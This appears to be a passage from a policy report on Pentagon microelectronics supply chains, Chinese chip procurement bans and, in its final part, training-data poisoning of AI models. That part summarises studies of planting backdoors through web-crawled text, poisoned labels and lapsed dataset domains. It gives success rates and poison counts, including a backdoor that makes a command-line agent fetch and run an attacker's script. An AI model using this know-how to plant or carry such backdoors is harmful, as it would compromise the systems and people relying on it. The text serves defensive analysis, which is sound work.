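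The Pentagon has been slow to move away from its trusted foundry model. Congress wanted security standards for the Pentagon's chip purchases by January 2021, but the Pentagon began the transition only in July 2020. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found the work still unfinished in May 2022. The National Security Agency (NSA) had declined to help lead it because it could not expand its capacity in time. Pentagon officials also said they could not plan a full switch until the new method was proven at least as protective as the old one. A congressional committee ordered the Inspector General's evaluation because it worried that this requirement was impossible to meet, given how hard it is to prove any security model.

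The panel had one pilot project to judge by. Contractors BAE and Raytheon designed three chips, two for an Intel process and one for GlobalFoundries, and supplied the evidence that a draft standard required. The companies already collected nearly all of it, except the country of origin. Sharing it was harder, because formats varied and some makers of design software wanted confidentiality agreements before anyone could see their programs' output. The pilot uncovered previously undetected vulnerabilities, which counts in the method's favour, but it covered only the lowest of three levels of assurance and left out packaging, which the panel considered one of the stages most at risk.

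The panel concluded that the Pentagon needs both systems and should stop treating them as rivals. Quantifiable assurance can give evidence that nobody has altered a part, while a trusted foundry can keep a classified design away from people without clearance. The panel objected to the word "quantifiable" because reviewers can weigh evidence about a chip but can't calculate how safe it is. It also wanted new money to go to design, packaging, testing and configuration rather than to more security around the wafers. Some members came from the chip industry, which would benefit from easier sales to the military, but government experts joined the consensus, and the findings kept a place for trusted foundries.

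NSA guidance has since moved in this direction. The agency's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defined the three levels of assurance, and in August 2026 it published a catalogue of threats to custom chips, with advice for the lowest level. Jamison (2026), in *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*, reports that the catalogue has 18 categories, including compromised design software and licensed blocks. The advice grades each threat by the access, technology and money an attacker would need, the damage the attack would do, and how precisely the attacker could aim it.

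Rambus, a company that sells chip technology, says the older rule still requires programmes to use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, while the guidance calls for extra checks on any stage that an accredited supplier doesn't handle. This is close to the combination that the panel wanted, but guidance for the two higher levels still hasn't appeared six years after the transition began.

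### Why little of this reaches AI chips

The great majority of chips in military systems are commercial products, and Coleman's panel described custom chips as a last resort. The rule about accredited suppliers does not apply to commercial products, and neither did quantifiable assurance, at least as the Pentagon was developing it in 2023. When an analyst queries a foundation model in a rented data centre, the model runs on GPUs that NVIDIA designed for the whole market. The Pentagon did not choose the plant that made them, see the design or watch the tests.

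The system would suit GPUs poorly even if their makers were willing to take part. Manufacturers make leading AI processors on processes they label 4 or 3 nanometres, several generations beyond the 12-nanometre process that DMEA had accredited. These processors also combine several chips and stacks of memory in a single package. According to Rambus, the NSA's new advice mainly covers single chips, with multi-chip modules, 3D packaging and firmware outside its main scope.

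The Pentagon's protection here comes mostly from the makers' own interest in keeping their designs secret and their customers satisfied. The panel thought this protection was strong, because the best plants guard their customers' designs so closely that attackers "would find almost everything else a softer target". William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told Aviation Today that access to the commercial supply chain was "absolutely essential". The fear of altered chips has done little to slow purchases of commercial AI hardware, because the strictest rules don't cover it. A cloud company can install thousands of GPUs without asking DMEA, while the GPS chip waited more than two years for a route to a foundry.

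The main concern with relying on TSMC's plants in Taiwan is foreign dependency, and Coleman's panel even named Taiwan among the allies from which the Pentagon could buy high-assurance chips. TSMC has begun to move some of the work to the United States. In October 2025, it and NVIDIA presented the first wafer of NVIDIA's Blackwell AI chips from a plant in Arizona, though at the time the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging before they became finished processors.

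### Secure Enclave and American production

Secure Enclave is the government's own project for advanced military chips. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) explains that in 2024 Congress set aside $3.5 billion of its subsidies for chip plants to create a secure supply for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. That September Intel (2024) announced that it had won up to $3 billion of this. Gleason's *Intel Secure Enclave* describes the project as a "protected overlay" on Intel's commercial plants that covers design, fabrication and packaging, so the company is not building a separate military factory. Coleman's panel had recommended this kind of arrangement, which includes two of the stages that the panel thought the Pentagon had neglected.

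Secure Enclave now has a working manufacturing process, Intel's leading-edge 18A. In July 2026 Intel completed RAMP-C, a Pentagon programme begun in 2021 to help military contractors and commercial firms design chips for 18A (Intel, 2026). Contractors have produced and tested early prototypes, and Intel is directing them to Secure Enclave for larger volumes. Intel does not name any weapon or system that already uses an 18A chip.

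Gleason, an Intel executive, has in mind uses in radars, infrared sensors and satellites, where electrical power is scarce and a more efficient chip allows more processing on board. Some of that processing will be AI, so the project could matter for a drone that has to recognise targets by itself. But Gleason concedes that a custom chip can take years to develop, and that cost and schedule often matter more than performance in military programmes.

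RAMP-C paid NVIDIA, which designs data-centre GPUs, and other companies to run test chips on Intel's 18A process. *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* (James, 2026) found no commitment to make NVIDIA's products on 18A, and Intel's foundry still earned little from outside customers.

The wider subsidy programme is helping in places. By April 2026 the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion, about 42% of the direct funding it had awarded to chip projects. But none of the nine projects it added between August 2025 and July 2026 will make AI processors. Seven produce materials such as magnets and refined metals, and the other two concern power semiconductors. GAO also found that the department had cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion and had cancelled or paused those in its national packaging programme, even though packaging was the step that kept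 Arizona's AI chips dependent on Taiwan. The Pentagon's own budget for trusted chips has also fallen, from $688 million spent in 2024 to $512 million requested for 2026, according to HigherGov's *Trusted & Assured Microelectronics*.

If a war cut off Taiwan, Intel could in principle make the radar and sensor chips that contractors had already designed for its 18A process, but it could not simply start making NVIDIA's GPUs. Their layouts are drawn for TSMC's process and do not work on Intel's, so engineers would have to redo much of the physical design and test it again before production could begin.

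## Tracing parts and banning them by origin

Trusted foundries do little to secure the commercial chips in an AI server, and no buyer can afford to take apart enough of them to be confident that they are safe. Congress has turned to a cruder test for such parts, based on who made them. The test works only if someone in the supply chain knows who made a part and passes that information on, and the Pentagon does not know who made the parts in most of what it buys.

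### What the Pentagon can see

GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) reports that over 200,000 companies help supply the Pentagon. The government's main procurement database has one field for whether a finished product comes from the United States and another for the single country that contributed most of its content. For 2020 to 2024, the first field showed the United States for about 95% of the Pentagon's spending on goods, and the second showed it for about 96%.

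Those percentages are of little use to anyone looking for a foreign chip, because the database gives one country for a whole product and doesn't list the chips inside it separately. It gives the United States as the origin for 114 of 115 contracts for the F-35 fighter, although some of the aircraft contained Chinese magnets. It also lists as American nearly all of the $1.3 billion of microcircuits that the Pentagon bought in those years. Some certainly were, since over $400 million went to accredited suppliers using domestic plants, but the Pentagon estimates that 88% of all chip production and 98% of assembly, packaging and testing take place overseas.

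In 2020 the Pentagon started a project called SCREEn to trace the suppliers of F-35 parts. The project now aims to identify the suppliers of about 40,000 parts, and by April 2025 it had the country of origin for the first two tiers of suppliers on 30,000 of them. But each part depends on many more companies beyond those tiers, and officials estimated that they had the origin of less than 10% of all the suppliers of components and raw materials.

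A broader mapping project covered 732 weapons and programmes, but its instructions ruled out extra spending and changes to contracts. It mostly traced suppliers only two tiers below the main contractor. It showed the Reaper drone's suppliers as mainly American, with some European, while a separate, deeper study found Chinese involvement further down. Officials had paused the mapping by March 2025.

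Most contracts don't oblige suppliers to say where they buy, so the Pentagon has to ask. When its logistics agency surveyed 63 suppliers, 22 refused or never replied, and only five had given complete answers by the time of GAO's study. Some didn't want the work of answering, and others didn't want to reveal proprietary information. Commercial tracing software, which pieces together supply chains from sources such as shipping records and press releases, can only partly replace suppliers' answers. The Air Force tested three such tools and found their maps 60 to 70% accurate. The Army knows far more about its ammunition, because the Pentagon develops the designs and owns the rights to them, whereas it has no such rights to a commercial AI server. The Army has found several Chinese sources in the supply chain for 155 mm shells.

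Suppliers also have a reason not to look for prohibited parts. Lockheed Martin told the Pentagon in 2023 and 2024 that it had found prohibited Chinese magnets in the F-35, which it builds. According to an official, production and the Pentagon's payments stopped for six months while the company replaced the magnets. Yet the Pentagon decided the magnets posed no safety risk and issued two waivers so that it could accept aircraft containing them. SCREEn helped check alternative suppliers but had not found the magnets. GAO thinks the Pentagon might never have known about them if Lockheed Martin had not reported them.

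Even a correct record can go out of date when a supplier's ownership changes. During a visit to the F-35 assembly line, officials found robotic arms from a German manufacturer that now belongs to a Chinese company. The Pentagon investigated and found no effect on the aircraft, but it identified some cybersecurity concerns, and Lockheed Martin disconnected the robots from the internet.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon test contract terms that require suppliers to state the country of origin. Officials disagree about the cost. Some say companies already have the information in their inventory software, while others expect it to be expensive, especially if the Pentagon asks for it after the contract is signed. GAO also recommended that the Pentagon give its new supply-chain office resources, priorities and deadlines, and put one organisation in charge of adopting the tracing practices that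 private companies use. The Pentagon agreed with all three recommendations, but GAO still listed them as open when a government shutdown interrupted its updates.

The Pentagon has since moved towards mandatory rules in narrower areas. *War Department Seeks Input on DFARS Rule for Printed Circuit Boards* (Jamison, 2026) describes a proposed ban on circuit boards from certain countries that emphasizes tracing where the boards were made. Another proposal would extend foreign-ownership disclosure to 38,000 contractors. Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders* reports objections from lawyers and procurement groups that this could delay purchases and that the exemption for commercial contractors is unclear.

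### Section 5949

The main origin ban on chips is Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for 2023. It names three Chinese companies: SMIC, a foundry; ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes DRAM, the working memory in computers; and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes storage chips. The secretary of defense or commerce can add any company they find to be owned by, controlled by or "otherwise connected to" the government of a country of concern. The initial countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

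From 23 December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include chips from these companies. For critical systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons, the ban also covers products that use another product containing such a chip. The FAR Council (2026), which writes the government's purchasing rules, gives the example of a ground station that controls a drone. If the drone contains a banned chip, the agency can't buy the station, even if the station itself has none. Mondaq's *US Government Procurement Semiconductor Prohibition Regulation Open for Comments* cautions contractors not to confuse this with the two-part ban on Huawei equipment, which works differently.

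The council published its proposed rule on 17 February 2026. Laws of this kind don't automatically apply to commercial off-the-shelf goods or very small purchases, but officials intend to include both because the government buys much of its electronics in these ways. They also intend to cover commercial IT and telecommunications services, such as cloud servers rented to the Pentagon, but not services such as hotel stays for its officers.

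The ban exempts systems that predate the deadline, so owners can leave banned chips in place and fit more as spares for as long as the systems last. The exemption also covers contractors' own equipment, so a data centre with servers bought in 2026 could apparently keep serving the Pentagon whatever memory they contain. Commercial products with no alternative source get an extra year, until 23 December 2028. If the government adds a company to the list after awarding a contract, that contract can normally continue unchanged.

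An agency head can also waive the ban for up to two years at a time after finding both that no compliant product is available when needed at a tolerable price and that the waiver isn't likely to compromise critical national security interests. The defence secretary can grant a waiver to any agency on national security grounds alone. The council describes waivers and exemptions as a bridge to compliance, though the draft doesn't limit how many times a two-year waiver can be renewed.

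The FAR Council's final rule was due by 23 December 2025, according to *FAR Council Kicks Off Rulemaking to Ban Certain Semiconductor Purchases*, a law firm's note from 2024, but the council does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. Companies can't safely wait for it, because the statute sets the start date, as JD Supra's *Proposed FAR Rule on Semiconductors* points out.

### One server, one Chinese chip

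Suppose that in early 2028 the Pentagon orders a new server for the imaginary image-analysis tool. A contractor buys it from a server maker, which buys the network card from a card maker, which buys a memory chip made by CXMT. Because CXMT is on the list, that chip, which may have cost a few dollars, makes the whole server unlawful to buy. An American company designed the server's AI accelerator and TSMC made it at its plant in Taiwan. The accelerator is allowed, since neither company is on the list.

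The contractor has to certify to the government that it has made a "reasonable inquiry", which in the draft means looking for any information the company already holds, including what it has learned from outside. A contractor is unlikely to know which memory is on a network card. It must then require the server maker to make its own inquiry and certify the result, and the server maker must do the same with the card maker, which has the parts list. In practice, a company that has no contract with the Pentagon therefore has to find the chip. Nobody has to open the server or hire an auditor, and each company may rely in good faith on its supplier's certificate unless it has reason to doubt it.

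If the card maker finds the chip in time, it can switch to another brand of memory. Otherwise the contractor must disclose the chip with its offer, and officials decide whether an exemption applies, whether to seek a waiver or whether to buy from someone else. If the chip is found after delivery, the contractor has 72 hours to report it in writing, though the statute would have allowed up to 60 days. A company that reports on time is safe from civil liability for products that others made, but if it assembled the product itself, it must also show a thorough and documented effort to find and remove banned chips. This only partly solves the problem that GAO found with the F-35, because an honest supplier can still lose the sale.

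If the card maker's purchasing clerk checks an old parts list and misses the banned part, the certificates would still go up the chain and the server would go onto the classified network. Nothing in the draft procedure would reveal the mistake, and the server would probably work normally. The council considered requiring a hardware bill of materials, a list of every component, but decided against it for now because of the cost and because few electronics companies use one. It relies on the consequences of non-compliance as a deterrent, although the statute itself contains no civil or criminal penalties. One clause makes certain chip designers pay to replace banned parts that they failed to disclose, but it applies only to designers that buy from SMIC or from companies added later, not to those that buy only CXMT or YMTC memory.

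Such a mistake is becoming easier to make. TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus* reported in August 2026 that HP, Asus and Acer had begun shipping small volumes of CXMT memory in some notebooks sold outside the United States. A manufacturer that does this has to keep two sets of parts separate for years.

The government expects the rule to cost $1.86 billion over ten years, $530 million of it in the first. Companies would bear all but about $61 million. The largest item in the first year is $194 million for reading the rule, at four hours for each of 550,000 registered businesses. The estimate allows a main contractor about 12 hours for its inquiry and a supplier about four, at a cost of $380. This looks optimistic given that SCREEn took five years on one aircraft, although looking for a few named companies is easier than recording the origin of everything.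 The council admits it has little information on how many products will have to change. It assumes that 2,295 companies will need to replace something they sell or use, at an average of $50,000, and that 115 of them will need to redesign a product, at an average of $325,000.

### Is origin a good measure of risk?

The first argument for judging parts by origin is cost. Taking apart enough AI processors to catch tampering can cost millions of dollars, while the supplier's inquiry costs $380. The two checks establish different things, but a company that controls a factory can tamper with chips far more easily than an outsider can, and a ban keeps a hostile state from using its own factories for this. The council makes essentially the same argument, stressing how many opportunities there are to insert malicious hardware or firmware during production.

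A list of names is also easy to enforce, because a contracting officer can apply it without understanding chips and a company can't escape it by showing that its product is safe. CXMT has tried a similar argument against a different list, the Pentagon's register of Chinese military companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*, it argues that its chips follow a standard civilian specification. That may well be true, but the register classifies the company rather than its chips.

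Akhter (2026), in *The True Cost of Cheap Chips*, argues that Chinese parts can give Beijing leverage even if nobody has tampered with them, because each Western order helps a state-backed company become a supplier that the world can't do without. Akhter, a data-centre lawyer at Microsoft writing in a personal capacity, wants the government to put CXMT under export controls even if Apple uses its memory only in products sold in China. The main evidence is Apple's history, including its transfer of Chinese customers' iCloud data to a state-owned operator in 2018. This is good evidence of pressure on a company that both manufactures and sells in China, but it is less relevant to the Pentagon, which does neither but buys from companies that do. ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* favours using Chinese memory in products bound for the Chinese market, since the extra supply would lower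 prices for Americans too. Shilov (2026), in *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*, reports that members of Congress instead asked the commerce secretary to ban all imports of Chinese memory and to urge allies to do the same.

Banning parts by origin misses many kinds of tampering. Section 5949 bans chips by company rather than by country, so it would allow a chip that a Korean firm makes in China, or one packaged there by a firm that isn't on the list. The ban also doesn't protect against a dishonest engineer in Texas or a corrupted design file in Taiwan. Much of the design, packaging and testing that worried Coleman's panel happens at companies that aren't on any list. A determined state can also sell compromised products under another company's brand, as Mossad did.

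The test also catches harmless parts. The F-35 magnets are the clearest case, since production stopped for months over a component that the Pentagon considered safe. Replacing them still had a rationale, because China could have stopped selling them, as it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two elements used in military electronics. Origin is a fairly direct measure of that danger but a much weaker guide to whether anyone has altered a particular chip, so the Pentagon would do better to defend its origin bans mainly as a way to reduce dependency.

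Even then, a ban reduces dependency only if somebody else can supply the part. Ordinary memory is a standard product with several makers, so the card maker could normally switch brands fairly easily, but in 2026 memory is scarce. Akhter writes that DRAM prices have roughly quadrupled since the previous autumn, and CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* cites estimates that data centres will take between 50% and 70% of the year's memory chips. If the shortage lasts until the ban begins, the Pentagon will be competing with the big AI companies for the same permitted chips, and it may often rely on the waiver for products that are "prohibitively expensive".

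## Poisoned training data and records of where data came from

Congress can ban a memory chip by naming its manufacturer, but much of the data used to train AI doesn't come from a company that Congress could name. The text used to train a foundation model comes from billions of web pages, many of which let anyone post a comment. An attacker could try to plant a behaviour in the model without a factory or a front company, and wouldn't appear on any list of suspect suppliers. To succeed, the attacker must get the planted text into the training set, and its effect must survive all later training. Researchers have tested these steps separately, but apparently nobody has publicly tested the whole sequence against a leading commercial model.

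### From a web page to a backdoor

Developers of foundation models usually start from a crawl, a bulk copy of web pages that software collects by following links. They reduce each page to plain text, remove duplicates and discard pages that are too short, too repetitive or badly written. They then pretrain the model on the remaining text.

If a few hundred of the remaining pages pair an unusual phrase with an odd continuation, training the model to predict the next word on those pages adjusts its weights to link the two. The phrase hardly ever occurs elsewhere, so the rest of the training data does little to weaken the link. The phrase becomes the trigger for a backdoor. In a vision model, the trigger could be a visual pattern that makes the model give a wrong label, such as "lorry" for a missile launcher.

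Most planted text never reaches pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much does. They scanned about 182,000 pages from a public crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real websites, they swapped planted comments into stored copies of the pages and ran the copies through the tools behind Dolma 3, an open training set. The step that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained them passed all the filters. Multiplying the three rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives an attempt on a randomly chosen page about a 0.13% chance of success.

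A rate of 0.13% is low, but the web is very large, and Wikipedia makes up only about half that share (0.067%) of the documents in Dolma 3. At 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try nearly 200,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues think automated posting could manage. The filters offer little protection because they screen for poor writing, not hostile intent. Pages with planted comments passed nearly as often as pages with their original comments, which passed 7.2% of the time.

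The estimate could be too high, since a stored copy of a page doesn't reveal every spam control on the live site. It also covers only one set of filters. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude may use better ones, so the 0.13% figure shouldn't be applied to them. Graf and colleagues also ruled out automated advertisements as a route for poisoning, because the adverts' text didn't appear in the crawl's plain text.

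Sites with human editors are vulnerable too. One analysis found that an attacker who edited Wikipedia just before its regular public snapshots could poison as much as 6.5% of the encyclopedia before editors reversed the changes. The NSA cites this analysis in *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from Australia, New Zealand and Britain.

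### How many documents it takes

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%. On that assumption, large models were fairly safe, because an attacker would have to plant a lot of text unnoticed. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens (words and word fragments), 0.1% is ten billion tokens.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, including the weights). Larger models got proportionally more clean text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, though some of the smaller ones got half or double that amount. Each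 training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The team trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of clean text and number of poisoned documents.

The implanted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. They measured perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a piece of text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack did not succeed with 100.

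The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the 12 billion training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion for the largest models. The poison worked about equally well in the largest models, even though it was more than 20 times as diluted. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

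In May 2025 the NSA and its partners suggested adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples, so that the model forgets them. Souly and colleagues' results, published five months later, indicate that this doesn't help much when the clean and poisoned data are part of the same training run. Training on clean data afterwards may help more. In a separate test, the team trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text alone gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data.

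The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. This may matter more to the Pentagon than the pretraining result, because contractors adapt models to military tasks by fine-tuning them on fairly small, specialised datasets.

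A backdoor that makes a model print gibberish has limited use as a weapon, because an analyst would notice at once and stop using the tool. Losing the tool at a moment the enemy chose could still do harm, though. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

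*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known early study of whether backdoors survive safety training. It fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that these could persist through it. It did not poison pretraining data, so it remained unclear whether backdoors from poisoned web data would last as long.

Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). Working mostly through a research fellowship at Anthropic, they trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text each. Poisoned documents supplied 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. The team then used clean data to train each model as a command-line agent, which receives a request in English and writes commands for a computer to run. They trained it first on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and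 finally on tasks that software could mark automatically.

The backdoor made the agent write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so a link that entered the model during pretraining could later serve any purpose the attacker chose. In one version, the trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to get the agent to read, for example on a web page. In the other, it was any file path containing a particular company's name. A user's own request may contain such a path, so the attacker doesn't have to deliver it.

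Hu and colleagues ran each of about 1,000 test prompts per trigger 32 times and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the malicious command appeared at least once. In the model with 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary-looking trigger and 10.5% with the rare one. Counting any success in 32 tries makes sense for an agent that encounters the trigger every day, but it makes the attack look more reliable than it is. On a single try, the command appeared 50.9% of the time with the ordinary-looking trigger and 1.8% with the rare one.

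The clean training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% at the end. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size. After the clean training, they never wrote the malicious command on a set of ordinary command-line tasks. A buyer who tested only for competence would therefore have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

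Larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. These are averages of three runs, and the runs at 1.7 billion ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so chance plays a large part. The trend is worrying, but three small models are a weak basis for predicting how vulnerable a much larger frontier model would be.

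The attack was much weaker with less poison. Each row below is a single run, measured after all the clean training.

| Parameters | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Share of training tokens | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Rare | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | Rare | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
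| 4 billion | Ordinary | 250 | 0.00005% | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0% |

The attack failed in all five runs the team tried with 250 documents, which covered three model sizes and both triggers, so Souly and colleagues' number doesn't apply to this kind of agent. The length of the documents explains only part of the difference. The 2,500 documents in the third row contained about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish, yet the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts. A more complicated behaviour that has to survive more training probably needs more poisoned data.

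For the ordinary trigger in the largest model, the threshold could be anywhere between 250 and about 500,000 documents, because Hu and colleagues tested nothing in between. The two runs with 50,000 documents gave 20.8% and 0.8%, which is too inconsistent to settle whether the number of documents or their share matters more. If an attacker needed 500,000, Graf and colleagues' estimate implies that they would have to try nearly 400 million web pages. A campaign of that size would be hard to hide, although a state could publish some of the material on its own websites.

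Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models generally keeping less of the poison's effect after clean fine-tuning than smaller ones. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no trigger. At the highest dose, the poisoned version of the largest model favoured the promoted company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Clean fine-tuning cut that gap to 2.6 points. One guess is that ordinary fine-tuning affects how a model compares things in general but rarely touches the link between one trigger and one command, though the two studies differ in many other ways. Together they suggest that whether a poison's effect survives fine-tuning depends heavily on what the attacker is trying to implant.

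Souly et al. and Hu et al. put the poison straight into their training sets, so neither team showed that an attack would survive a crawl or get past a frontier developer's filters. Many developers add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on high-quality data, and Hu et al. don't know how it would affect a backdoor.

Neither team attacked a military system. On a properly isolated classified network, the command in Hu and colleagues' experiment would fail because the agent couldn't reach the attacker's server. But if the contractor's engineers build the imaginary image-analysis tool using a coding agent on internet-connected machines, the attacker could get into the tool's code before it reaches the classified network. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run than to guarantee clean data. They suggest confining the agent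 to a restricted environment, giving it as few permissions as possible and asking a person to approve risky actions. Those measures would suit an agent that writes commands, but they would not help an analyst whose model leaves a launcher out of its answer.

Evidence of real attacks is scarce. NCSC-NZ and its partners write that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data, but their short case study doesn't name a victim or describe what the attackers achieved. This makes it weaker evidence of real attacks than the experiments are that such attacks are possible.

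### Military images and the people who label them

Many military models learn from images rather than web text. Maven, for example, analyses satellite imagery, drone footage and data from other military sensors, according to Tech Policy Press' *The good, bad and really weird AI provisions*. An outsider can add to web text by posting a comment, but would need access to the sensor, the network or the storage to alter drone footage directly. Ordinary security measures are designed to prevent that access.

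However, the enemy has some control over what the camera sees. An army that parks inflatable launchers in a field may fool the people who later label the footage, and a model trained on their labels will learn to identify the decoys as real launchers. This is ordinary military deception, but its effect lasts longer. Records of where the images came from would not reveal it, because the images are genuine, the records are accurate and nobody has broken into any system.

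Labelling is probably the more exposed step. Before a vision model can learn to find launchers, someone has to draw a box around each one in thousands of frames and label it. The work is slow and repetitive, so a developer has good reason to hire an outside firm, which may hire subcontractors. A dishonest labeller, who already has authorised access to the data, could start building a backdoor without altering any pictures, by labelling launchers that have a certain roof pattern as lorries. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an attacker might infiltrate them, but also that researchers have studied how practical this is much less than they have studied attacks through the web.

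A developer can give the same image to two people who don't know each other and investigate where they disagree. If only one of them is dishonest, every false label produces a disagreement. The developer can also mix in images whose correct labels it already knows. Neither method catches a decoy that fools everyone. Both methods cost money, and double labelling roughly doubles the work. For classified images, the labellers also need security clearances, so fewer people can do the work.

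A shortage of training data makes all of this harder. There may be millions of photographs of lorries but only a few dozen of a new launcher, and most of those may show it on parade rather than under camouflage. With so few genuine examples, a handful of bad ones could have a large effect. The developer will also be tempted to start from a model already trained on public images, or to fill the gaps with an open dataset, so even a system whose final training uses secret footage may depend on data from the open web.

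Some open image collections are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. The NSA describes how anyone can buy a website's address after its owner lets the registration lapse, and then put different pictures there. Its guidance estimates that about $1,000 often buys enough addresses to poison such a dataset effectively, and that $60 could be enough for one called COYO-700M, so individuals as well as states could afford to do this.

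The remedy takes little work. The publisher lists a checksum for each picture, and the user discards any download that doesn't match. This protects a contractor from pictures that someone replaced after the list came out, but not from pictures poisoned before then.

The figure of 250 documents can't be applied to any of these image datasets, because Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both tested language models, which learn from a different kind of data than models that find vehicles in video. No case of poisoned imagery in a US military system appears to have been publicly confirmed. The danger from labellers and open datasets is plausible because the opportunities for poisoning are easy to see, but nobody has publicly measured it.

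### What a record of origin can establish

Because neither filters nor competence tests reliably detect poisoning, official guidance relies heavily on records of where data came from. The NSA, in advice written partly for defence contractors and owners of national security systems, recommends recording the origin of each piece of data and every later change in a ledger that allows new entries but no alterations to old ones. It also recommends that the original supplier digitally sign the data and that anyone who revises it sign the revision.

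A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular cryptographic key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. If investigators discover that someone labelling military images was working for a foreign intelligence service, signed revisions let them find every box that person drew, remove those labels and retrain the model. Without such records, they might have to discard the whole dataset.

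An AI bill of materials applies the same idea to a finished system, as a structured list of its models, datasets and software. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which includes CISA, published the minimum contents of such a list. They include a checksum for each model, the names of the companies that trained or fine-tuned it, its lineage (such as the earlier model it came from) and a signature from whoever compiled the list. The list also identifies the datasets and where they came from, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports.

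If researchers found that a popular image collection contained poison, the Pentagon could search bills of materials like this one for every system that had used it. At present an official might have to telephone each contractor, and GAO's study of hardware suppliers suggests that many would fail to answer. But the G7's minimum contents for such lists are voluntary, and whoever compiles a list may not have made the product. A contractor who builds on a company's closed model can record only what the company discloses, which may not include the web pages used to train the model.

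Even a complete and accurate record of where web text came from can't show that the text is harmless. Suppose an attacker plants a poisoned comment on a hobbyist website, and a crawler copies the page. The developer logs the address and date, computes a checksum, signs the file and lists the dataset in the bill of materials. A contractor who later fine-tunes the model would find every signature valid, because the records are true and nobody has altered the file since the crawl, even though the file still contains the poisoned comment.

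The NSA and its partners write of web-crawled datasets that "There are no trusted curators to detect malicious edits." A checksum needs an original to compare with, and a page that changes every week has no trusted original. They therefore advise organisations that can't check such data properly not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust. For organisations that do use it, they suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. That would stop someone who had bought a few lapsed web addresses, but it would be less effective against the kind of automated posting that Graf and colleagues describe, which can put the same claim on many sites.

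The agencies also want suppliers of datasets and foundation models to certify that their data contains no *known* compromised material. A supplier can honestly sign this for poisoned data if it hasn't found the poison, even if it didn't look very hard. Like the suppliers' certificates for banned chips, the certificate mainly discourages a company from hiding a problem it has already found. It would be more useful if the supplier also had to describe its filters and show test results, which the guidance treats as an ideal.

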